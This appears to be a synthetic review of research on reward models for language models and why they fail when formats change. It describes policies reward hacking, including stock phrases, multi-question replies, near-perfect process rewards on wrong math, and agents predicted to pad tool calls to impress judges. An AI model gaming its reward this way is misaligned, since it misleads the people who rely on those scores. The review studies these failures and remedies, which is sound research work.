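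The first experiment used ordinary single-turn training. A 35-billion-parameter policy wrote the next reply in existing counseling conversations, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored it. The team checked the results with MindEval, a test in which a language model rates ten-turn conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. The reward score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

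The policy had learned patterns that look harmless in any single reply. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A judge comparing two stories has no reason to object to the word, because the repetition is visible only across many stories.

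In the multi-turn experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation, and another language model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, wrote the patient's messages in between. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score was the reward for all of them. If the policy kept replying "Okay", the reward model's input would now include the repetition, which might lower the scores.

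The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Some hacks were the same as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once or asking the patient to choose between ready-made interpretations ("is it more that X, or is it that Y?"). Others included retelling what the patient had already said and ending with a stock question such as "Anything else I can support you with?" Giving a reward model the conversation history evidently does not ensure that it penalizes repetition.

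The team's remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties during training:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that scored above average for their prompt, because training reinforces those replies. It can then add one penalty to a list, written as a rule that a judge can apply to a single reply. A smaller language model checks every reply against the list, and the system drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. In multi-turn training, each penalty counts at most once per conversation.

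Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means judges prefer the higher-scoring reply 62% of the time, so a single 0.5 penalty cancels a preference of that size. If one reply scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties, its reward is 0.4, and a plainer reply that scores 0.9 wins. The method thus applies a rule to each reply to address a pattern that people can see only across many replies.

The table gives the single-turn results. The creative-writing scores are out of 100.

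| Training | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In multi-turn training, too, the counseling scores stayed high with the penalties.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself by retraining it on the original 30,000 preference pairs plus about 15,000 new ones made from the hacks they had found. Its accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy trained against it learned mostly different hacks. A list of known flaws is therefore useful during training but doesn't make a reward model safe to optimize against afterwards.

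The same language model wrote the penalties and scored the counseling conversations, which could favor the new method. But when two other language models scored the same conversations, the new method's final advantage was at least as large. No real patients took part. Some of the penalties target things that counselors often do deliberately, such as restating what a patient has said, and patients may mind these less than the penalties imply.

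### Do policies get worse in longer conversations?

Developers could worry less about single-turn rewards if policies answered equally well at any point in a conversation. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each model the same request twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages on related topics. The request could be understood and answered without the earlier messages. GPT-4.1 compared the two replies. If the conversation made no difference, each reply would win half the time.

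For nine of the ten models, the reply in the conversation won less than half the time. The rate was 40% for GPT-5 Chat, 48% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for the open model Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters. For the tenth, a small Qwen model, it was 53%. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Graf and colleagues then trained a smaller Olmo model on synthetic conversations. Adding 10,000 of them to its preference data raised the rate from 35% to 41% and hardly affected its scores on single-turn tests. When they instead used 10,000 example conversations for fine-tuning, the rate rose from 30% to 43%, but accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 66.7% to 61.4%.

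These preference pairs were made by adding an invented history before an existing request and its two replies, so the two conversations in each pair probably differ only in the last turn. If so, pairs that differ only there can teach a policy to handle a long history, which is more than the argument for *MUSIC* might suggest. But the requests were complete in themselves, so neither training nor testing required the policy to ask for missing information or correct its own earlier mistake.

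### Why two studies of "try again" disagree

Two 2025 studies tested whether training on several turns improves reasoning, and reached opposite conclusions. Both used problems with known answers, so a program could check each answer and no reward model was involved.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, found that ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning makes models bad at revising. In about 70% of the cases where their single-turn model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time. They then trained models to keep trying after a message such as "Try again". The reward for a correct answer shrank with each attempt, and the model lost reward for repeating itself. This raised the success rate within five attempts by up to 14%.

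Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, started from the same 3-billion-parameter model that the other team used in its main experiments. They found that multi-turn training gave no clear advantage even when the model had eight turns to solve a problem, and that it made the model worse at answering in one turn.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the first team counted attempts. In its main comparison, the team gave the single-turn model five independent attempts, but told the multi-turn model after each wrong answer that it was wrong. This feedback helps even a model that reasons no better, because the model can avoid repeating wrong answers. If a model guesses among five equally likely answers, five independent guesses will include the right one 67% of the time, while five guesses without repeats will always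 include it. When both models took the same five-turn test, the advantage of multi-turn training at its peak shrank to a little over 6%.

The problems also differed in difficulty. Liu, Song and colleagues used only GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The other team's results for its 3-billion-parameter model show that GSM8K leaves little room for improvement:

| Test | Single-turn training | Multi-turn training |
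|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| Problems like those used in training | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| TheoremQA (university-level theorems) | 32.0% | 40.8% |

On GSM8K, then, the two teams nearly agree.

The rewards explain some of the rest. Two of the three multi-turn methods that Liu, Song and colleagues tried gave full reward for a correct answer however late it came, so training did little to favor getting it right the first time. The third method gave less reward for late answers, as the other team's did, and largely avoided the loss in single-turn accuracy. None of the three penalized repeated answers.

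Their test may also have hidden the benefit of revising. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same output every time, so eight independent attempts were worth little more than one. The single-turn model scored about the same with eight turns of feedback, as we would expect if it usually repeated its answer.

Multi-turn training thus seems to help when problems are hard enough to need several attempts and the reward favors early, varied answers. But neither study is a good guide to clarifying questions. Liu, Song and colleagues distinguish tasks that provide all the necessary information at the start from tasks in which later turns supply some of it. A math problem is of the first kind, since a failed attempt adds little except that one answer is wrong. They argue that most multi-turn use is also of the first kind, but that seems doubtful for an assistant.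 For example, when a user writes "I already pushed it" in a later turn, the answer depends on that new fact.

### Scoring the steps of a reasoning model

An agent works in many steps, and a developer may want to reward the good ones before the final result is known. *Process reward models* do this for reasoning by scoring each step of a solution. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a process reward model built for ordinary mathematical models also works for reasoning models, which write long trains of thought and often check themselves along the way.

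At each step, the model drafted five continuations, and the process reward model chose one to keep. This improved the accuracy of ordinary mathematical models by up to 75% in relative terms. The three reasoning models did not benefit, and their accuracy fell by as much as 14%. The subject was still mathematics, so the failure looks like response shift.

To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues examined the reward model's internal activity. A linear formula using activity in the second of the model's 28 layers could predict more than 60% of the variation in the final score for text from reasoning models, but almost none for text from ordinary models. This suggests that the reward model was reacting to surface features of the reasoning text. The team also identified 50 internal features that were more active on reasoning models' text, 40 of which responded to formatting such as spacing and special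 characters.

This doesn't prove that formatting caused the bad choices. The team selected those features because they distinguish two kinds of text that are formatted differently, and did not report switching the features off to see whether the choices improved. Another possible cause is that a step such as "Wait, that can't be right" looks bad by itself but leads to a better solution, much like a clarifying question. The study tested only one process reward model.

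Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Under Attack* that a policy trained against reward models that score each reasoning step earned almost perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics problems right. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its score, but the reward models often failed to detect errors inserted into the reasoning. This is a clear failure of optimization transfer, since a program could have checked the answers.

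### Scoring an agent's whole record

For tasks with tools, a reward model can instead score the whole *trajectory*, the record of the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, their results and the agent's replies. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a test of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same request and tools, but in one the agent handled the task better.

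The table compares a large reward model that gives each trajectory a single score with two language models that read a pair of trajectories and pick the better one.

| Task | INF-ORM, 70 billion | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one turn, easy | 79.9% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Planning, several turns, hard | 65.0% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| Recovering from tool errors | 69.8% | 73.8% | 69.4% |
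| Refusing harmful requests | 58.5% | 55.9% | 84.8% |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 66.9% | 63.7% | 69.7% |
| Average over all seven categories | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.5% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average of all the judges tested. INF-ORM came close, but its average was 26 points below the 95.1% it scored on RewardBench, a test of single replies, in the comparison by Peng and colleagues. This drop means that a high score on single replies is a poor guide to how well a reward model will judge agents. It doesn't measure the effect of format alone, because the two tests also differ in difficulty.

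The refusal category has only 51 pairs, so a score of 58.5% could come from guessing. GPT-5's 84.8% is too high for that, and the contrast with its score on hard planning suggests that judging agents involves several separate abilities. *ToolRM* (2025) introduces another test of reward models on tool use and also reports large gaps, even for strong models.

The errors themselves suggest how a policy might exploit these judges:

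- They favored agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly.
- They rewarded an agent for retrying after an error even if it repeated exactly the call that had failed.
- When the user changed the request halfway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan.
- After many helpful turns, they often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end.

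An agent trained on such judgments could score well by appearing to do a lot of work. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not train such an agent, so this is a prediction.

They also found that accuracy dropped sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with several judges doing worse than chance. The average trajectory length ranged from about 1,200 to 6,600 tokens across categories, so few pairs can have been that long, and the size of the drop is uncertain. Language models also produced the preference labels. Two people who checked 291 of the pairs mostly agreed with each other about which trajectory was better, but they followed the researchers' criteria and had not asked for the tasks. The results therefore show how well ranking transfers to a written standard that users may not share.

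### Spoken replies

A text-only reward model can score the words of a spoken reply but not its sound. If two recordings, one lively and one flat, contain the same words, the model receives the same input for both and must give them the same score.

In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that also takes audio as input. Some of its training pairs compared a recording of real people with a synthetic version of the same dialogue. Others compared a dialogue in a written style with a conversational rewrite, using the same synthetic voices for both. On the pairs with identical words, the new model picked the human recording 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that can process audio. Gemini did better on conversational style, where it was right 98.8% of the time.

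However, a model that recognizes a human voice does not necessarily predict what listeners prefer. The researchers assumed that real speech is better and did not base these labels on listeners' choices. An assistant's voice is always synthetic, so its developer needs to know which of two synthetic replies people would rather hear. Lu and colleagues present evidence that their model responds to expressiveness as well as to traces of synthesis, but only listeners can confirm that it ranks an assistant's replies correctly.

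Training on listeners' choices does seem to help. Cho and colleagues, who found that people have less patience for long answers when they hear them, also collected 20,000 preference pairs from annotators who listened to both responses. They trained language models on these pairs and added instructions based on advice for radio presenters. On average, the adapted responses beat or tied with the original model's in 76.2% of head-to-head comparisons. This is some evidence of optimization transfer, but the feedback was itself given on speech rather than text.

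Training for speech could also make a model's written answers worse. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checks for this with two versions of a set of tasks, one with written-style reference answers and one with reference answers suited to speech.

Few studies have directly tested text-trained reward models on spoken replies. Broukhim and colleagues collected ratings of the same 100 pairs of responses from readers and listeners. A developer could run a small test by scoring those pairs with a text-trained reward model and comparing how often it agrees with each group.

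## Why do reward models fail when the format changes, and what helps?

Reward models learn whatever predicts the labels, including features that have little to do with quality. When the format changes, those features can make a reward model underrate good responses or overrate bad ones. Researchers have traced these failures to several parts of training, and each remedy they have tried addresses only some of those causes.

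### Surface cues

Length is the most familiar of these features. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred response was the longer one 56% to 59% of the time in three preference datasets about helpfulness, but only 34% to 43% of the time in three about avoiding harm, probably because refusals tend to be short. A reward model that had learned only to prefer longer responses would do better than guessing on the helpfulness datasets and worse than guessing on the others. Wang and colleagues' forum-trained reward model began with much the same rule and took a long time to learn the exceptions. Lists, headings and bold text can mislead a reward model in the same way.

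Such counts show which shortcuts are available, but not whether a reward model uses them. Researchers can test this by changing the surface of a response while keeping its meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to the response pairs in RewardBench. Some put the text in quotation marks or add spaces around the punctuation. Others paraphrase it, add typos, or convert it to speech and back. Most changes affect both responses in a pair equally, so the better response should remain better.

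The team tested ten of the highest-ranked open reward models, and all of them lost accuracy, in some cases falling below 50%. Among the seven that were ordinary reward models that output a score, the most accurate on the original text was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes, so a standard leaderboard is a poor guide to which model will stay accurate in a new format.

The clearest case involved the math problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, reward models' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The models still got most pairs right, so they were not relying on the box alone, but their original scores overstated how well they could evaluate mathematics.

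As a remedy, the team trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. In simplified form, the loss for a response y with a human rating s is

loss = (r(y) − s)² + α (r(y) − r(y′))²

where y′ is a paraphrase of y written by a language model, and α is 10. Suppose people rated a git answer 1.0, and the reward model gives the original wording 1.2 and the paraphrase 0.4. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 6.4, so training mostly pulls the two scores together. The table shows accuracy on the original text and then on the rewritten text.

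| Test | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Although the model was trained only on paraphrased responses, it was also more robust to typing errors, stray quotation marks and most of the other changes. This matters because nobody can list in advance every way a new interface will differ. However, the model was less accurate on the original text in all four categories. In harder chat, the drop in accuracy between original and rewritten text shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text. In safety, which the training data didn't cover, the new model was less accurate on the rewritten text as well.

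Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same ratings also reduced the drops, but by less. Explicitly training for similar scores therefore helped beyond the effect of the extra data.

Wu and colleagues used both reward models for best-of-N sampling, with N = 64. A language model preferred the responses chosen by the consistency-trained model up to 59% of the time. Among responses of nearly equal length, it preferred them 52% to 58% of the time, in samples of 100 to 250 pairs. This is weak evidence of optimization transfer, because the smaller advantages could be due to chance and the judge was the same language model that wrote the paraphrases. Still, consistency training acts before a policy starts to exploit a cue, while the evolving penalties that Baldo and colleagues used act afterwards.

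### A scoring head or word probabilities

How a reward model computes its score also affects how it handles new wording. Most of the reward models described so far are *explicit*. The language model turns a prompt x and response y into a list of numbers h, called a hidden representation, and a small extra layer u (the scoring head) combines those numbers into a score. An *implicit* reward model has no scoring head and uses the probabilities that the language model gives to the words:

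explicit score = u · h(x, y)

implicit score = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the model after training, π₀ is the same model before training, and β is a constant. The same ratio appears in the KL penalty. A response gets a high implicit score if training has made the model more likely to write it. Direct preference optimization, which Kumar and colleagues used on Reddit votes, also produces this score, so developers can get a reward model without training a separate one.

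Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain why this convenience has a drawback. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 100%, so when training makes one word more likely, it makes other words less likely, including many that mean nearly the same thing.

Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word reply, and training teaches a language model to prefer "Yes" to "No". The model computes probabilities from a raw number for each word, so training raises the number for "Yes" by 1 and lowers the number for "No" by 1. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

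| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 70% | 0.55 |
| Sure | 30% | 19% | −0.45 |
| No | 20% | 5% | −1.45 |
| Never | 10% | 6% | −0.45 |

The model ranks "Yes" above "No", as intended. But it gives "Sure" and "Never" the same score, although one means yes and the other no. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if responses are one token long and training leaves the hidden representations unchanged, an implicit reward model ranks responses it never saw in training no better than chance.

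An explicit model can do better because its update works through meaning. After training on one pair, the score of a new response changes in proportion to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

If the language model represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly, raising the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure". This transfer depends on how well the language model's hidden representations capture meaning, and it mostly learned those representations before anyone collected votes.

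An implicit model can do worse than chance when responses are longer. In a controlled experiment, the team trained small models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time.

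This experiment used just eight handwritten replies, so the team also trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two ordinary datasets.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
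| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models were more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but they also lost more points (8.7 compared with 4.4). The contrast is far larger on differently worded mathematics, but that test is the part of RewardBench with the boxed answers, so layout may account for some of the 98.8%.

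When reward models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones beat those with a scoring head by about 10 points. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. A scoring head is therefore safer when the target assistant words its answers differently from the source assistant, but this is less clear when its users ask about different subjects.

Some researchers had suggested that implicit models are also weaker because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. Learning to judge responses evidently doesn't require learning to write them, because their implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit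 model, but couldn't produce a single valid route.

### Confidence in unfamiliar responses

A wrong ranking does less damage when the reward model gives it a probability near 50%, because the developer can then discount it. This works only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives its choices a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. Miscalibration is usually measured by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. In the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, the average gap was 14.5 percentage points for English summaries. It fell to 10.8 with translated prompts and rose to 20.0 with translated responses.

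To vary how unfamiliar the responses were, the team replaced, deleted or inserted words at random. When responses were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was often confidently wrong. When they were heavily garbled, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the unaltered summaries. Good calibration does not make a reward model useful, though, because one that guesses at random and assigns a probability of about 50% is also well calibrated. Results for translated responses resembled those for text with about 15% of its words changed, which is in the overconfident range. Responses from a new interface will probably fall in that range too, since they are usually fluent and only somewhat different from the training data.

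LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs with an *energy score*, which they calculated from the two responses' reward scores:

energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The energy score is based on the idea that reward scores tend to be high for text like the training data, so a low reward score, which means high energy, suggests unfamiliar text. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar pair, the energy score identified the unfamiliar one 73% of the time when the responses were translated and 63% of the time when the prompts were, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too unreliable to decide which individual responses to trust, although an average over thousands of responses might show that something has changed.

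The result may be modest partly because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2, the energy is −1.5, and adding 1 to both scores lowers it to −2.5. A difference in energy between two prompts may therefore have nothing to do with familiarity. Two bad answers to a familiar question would also look unfamiliar.

More recent work tries to make the probabilities themselves accurate. Process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that these estimates were too high, especially when a weaker language model had written the solution or the problems were hard. The same partial solution is less likely to succeed if the language model completing it is prone to mistakes, so a single estimate can't be accurate for every model. Calibration brought the average error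 close to zero across different models and datasets.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests whether calibration survives reinforcement learning, when the policy keeps changing its responses. The reward was a judge model's calibrated probability that an answer was correct. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy had not found a way to earn undeserved reward. This is encouraging for response shift, but the researchers could check every answer against a key, which isn't possible for judgments such as whether a user will find an explanation too long.

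The simplest calibration method, which divides every score by the same number, also can't change how responses are ranked, so best-of-N sampling would make the same choices as before. For example, halving the scores turns a prediction of 73% into one of 62%, which may be better calibrated but still favors the same response.

### Disagreement between reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that score the same response. A wide spread in their scores is another sign that the response is unfamiliar, since the scores tend to be similar where the training data determined the answer and to differ where it did not. Developers can make the reward more cautious by using the lowest score instead of the average.

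| Git answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

In this made-up example, answer A has the higher average score, but B has the higher minimum score. If the first two models overrated A because of a quirk in its layout, the third model's low score prevents a mistake when the developer chooses by the minimum. The developer must put the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

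The method fails when all the models in the ensemble make the same mistake. Three reward models trained on the same forum votes may all have learned that long answers are better. They will then agree on a long, bad answer, and the spread of their scores will be small. *Helping or Herding?* concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. For a developer reusing feedback, the most worrying errors come from the source interface, because every model trained on that feedback can inherit them.

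### Drift away from what the language model knew

The scoring head works well on paraphrases because the underlying language model already represents meaning. Training on one set of preferences can disturb those representations by moving them toward features that matter only in that set. Le and colleagues studied this in *weak-to-strong* training, where a small model labels data for a larger one. Researchers use this setup to imitate a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

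A small "teacher" first learned from a dataset's original preference labels. It then labeled further pairs from the same dataset, and a "student" with 8 billion parameters learned from those labels. Le and colleagues tested the student on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness, without any training on them. To limit drift, they added a penalty that they call an anchor:

loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared change in the hidden representations)

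They measured the change on response tokens only, against a frozen copy of the student from before training, and set λ to 0.0001. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset. Each figure in the last row comes from a separate model trained on the dataset named at the top of the column.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
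| Teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, HelpSteer3's original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model, test dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The ordinary student's results were satisfactory on HelpSteer3 but barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, so a developer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would have missed the failure. Anchoring added almost 7 points on Anthropic Helpful, but the student was still more than 11 points behind a model trained on that dataset's own labels.

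Across all 24 combinations of training and test data, the ordinary students trailed such a model by 6.4 points on average. Le and colleagues found that about 5.2 points of this gap remained even when the large model learned from the source dataset's original labels. The other 1.15 came from using the weak teacher's labels instead. Anchoring reduced that part to 0.23 points, but most of the gap came from moving from one dataset to another.

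Reducing drift did not always help. Le and colleagues tried three strengths of anchor, and the weakest generally worked best. The strongest kept the representations closest to the original but made the reward model less accurate, so some change is necessary. With a similar penalty on changes to its weights, the reward model transferred better to UltraFeedback but worse to Anthropic Helpful. When Qwen models moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the anchored student scored 56.8%, below both the ordinary student and the teacher at 59.4%. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and labelers, and the team doesn't claim that drift alone explains the failures.

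In a small test of practical use, the anchored models picked the best of four responses about 2 points more often than the ordinary ones. But every anchored model learned from a teacher's labels, so it is still unclear how much an anchor would help a reward model trained directly on people's votes.

### Using unlabeled text from the target

Anchoring needs no data from the target interface, but developers usually have some, because a working assistant produces large numbers of requests and responses even if nobody rates them. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) use this unlabeled text to make the reward model's internal representations of source and target data similar.

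Their model has two small heads on top of one language model. The reward head learns preferences from labeled source pairs. The other head, called a critic, learns to score source text high and target text low. The language model then adjusts its hidden representations to bring the critic's average scores for the two closer together. Training alternates between these steps until the critic can hardly distinguish a forum answer from an assistant's answer. The reward head should then treat them alike.

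The table compares this method, which uses no target labels, with training on source labels alone and with training on target labels. The first two rows give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source → target | Source labels only | Domain-invariant | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit answers in English → Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62% | 66% | 66% |
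| Tidied-up Reddit posts → the original posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Parts of student essays → whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The method did as well as training on target labels for the translated answers. It closed about half the gap for the tidied posts, a case closer to the difference between a polished forum and the hasty messages people send to an assistant. It helped little with the essays, where the target task was different. Judging whether a paragraph supports its claim is only a small part of judging a whole essay.

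The same idea can help when training itself changes the policy's responses. Wu and Choudhury used prompts that a policy should either answer or refuse, which let them measure the true reward objectively. After each round of reinforcement learning, they matched the reward model's representations to the policy's latest responses. The policy improved faster than one trained against a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This supports optimization transfer across changing responses within a single task.

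Training on unlabeled text before fine-tuning also helps. *GRAM* (2025) describes a reward model trained first on unlabeled data, including summarization material, and then on 5,000 labeled summarization examples. Its accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 56.5% without the first stage. Some of this gain would probably have come from unlabeled data of any kind, since accuracy generally rose with the amount of data. The result is evidence of starting-point transfer, because the reward model still needed labels from the task it was tested on.

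### When people want something different

All these methods try to make a reward model apply the same standard to unfamiliar text, but they don't help it apply a different one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can do that when the request says what the user wants. For each of its 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail, and then a request to suit each response. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition calls for the short, formal response, while a request for a talk to teenagers calls for the chatty one.

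Each response is the right choice for one request and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that favors the same kind of response whatever the request can't do well. Zhou and Li tested 24 models. The table compares four models: the best ordinary reward model, a much larger general-purpose model that they prompted to rank all four responses, and an explicit and an implicit reward model built on the same base.

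| Reward model | Right response in a pair | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranking all four | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Tulu 3, explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3, implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |

Random guessing would give 50% and 25%. Size alone didn't solve the problem. When Zhou and Li expressed the same request in three ways, the large model produced the same ranking all three times in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for Skywork. The explicit version of Tulu 3 beat the implicit one, which fits Razin and colleagues' account. The requests were synthetic, and real users may state their wishes less clearly. No one trained a policy on the rewards.

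The benchmark suggests that stating users' preferences in the reward model's prompt could help. For example, a developer who knows that people who listen to answers want only one command can add this to the prompt. This turns a preference shift into a prompt shift, which a reward model has some chance of handling. But the developer must first learn what listeners want, and can't determine that from the source feedback or unlabeled conversations.

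Suppose two groups of assistant users send identical requests and receive identical responses, but one group prefers complete answers and the other prefers short ones. Every method that uses only forum votes and unlabeled text will produce the same reward model for both groups, because those inputs are the same for both. If that model matches the first group's preference on 65% of the pairs the groups disagree about, it matches the second group's on the other 35%, so no improvement in training can raise both figures.

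Wu and Choudhury's mathematics contains the same limit. They prove that

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) × distance

where the distance is between the source and target text, and K limits how quickly the reward can change as the text changes. The proof assumes that one true reward function applies to both domains. If target users rank the responses differently, the bound no longer holds, however small the distance.

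They give an example of how matching can go wrong. Suppose the source task is to find the one vegetable in a list of fruit, and the target task is to find the one fruit in a list of vegetables. A model could match the two kinds of list and still learn to choose "whatever isn't fruit". That rule would always be right in the source task but always wrong in the target task, and no one could detect the error from the unlabeled lists.

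The remedies therefore differ in what they need as well as in what they can repair.

| Remedy | Needed from the target | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Nothing | Response shift in wording and layout, and some prompt shift |
| Scoring head | Nothing | Response shift in wording |
| Ensemble | Nothing | Response shift, where the members disagree |
| Anchoring | Nothing | Part of prompt and response shift |
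| Domain-invariant training | Unlabeled text | Prompt and response shift, if the task stays similar |
| Recalibration | Some labels | Misplaced confidence, but not the ranking |
| Fine-tuning on target users' judgments | Labels | All four shifts, as far as the labels reach |

Only the last of these corrects feedback shift, because the others use the source labels unchanged. Developers can use information from the source to correct some distortions in those labels, such as those caused by unequal audiences. Correcting preference shift requires asking the target's users, because only they can provide the missing information.

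## How can transfer be tested before a model is trained on the reward?

A developer with a reward model trained on another product's feedback will usually first check its accuracy on held-out data from that product. That accuracy can be high even if training on the reward makes the policy worse. A full training run would reveal the problem, but it is expensive, and users may be the ones who discover it. Cheaper tests can catch many failures earlier if they use the target product's requests, responses and users.

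### Why source accuracy is not enough

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Let r(y) be the value of response y to target users and r̂(y) the reward model's score. Then

error = average of |r̂(y) − r(y)| over the training data

regret = highest r(y) of any response − r(ŷ)

where ŷ is the response with the highest score r̂. However small the error is, the regret can be close to 1. Take a worthless response that makes up one ten-thousandth of the training data, give it a score of 1, and score every other response correctly. The error is only 0.0001, but a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response will always give the worthless one.

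The damage depends on how hard the developer optimizes. If the policy writes the worthless response as often as it appears in the data, best-of-64 sampling will select it for about 0.6% of prompts. Further training could raise that share to 100%.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a reward correlates with the true reward on the original policy's responses, but optimizing it produces a policy worse than the original. In one experiment, a small reward model provided the training reward and a larger one served as the true reward. Their scores were correlated on the original policy's responses. Training without a penalty for drifting from that policy lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while the best run with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8.

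They also prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [reward gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the original policy's scores, and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards on that policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. It penalizes responses that used to be rare more heavily than KL does.

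For best-of-N sampling, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1. If ρ is 0.8 and the reward scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 raises the reward by 1.03 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44. Best-of-64 raises the reward by 2.34, but the bound falls to −1.3, so a correlation measured on ordinary responses no longer guarantees any improvement. The true gain could still be large, and would be about 1.9 if the two rewards were jointly normal.

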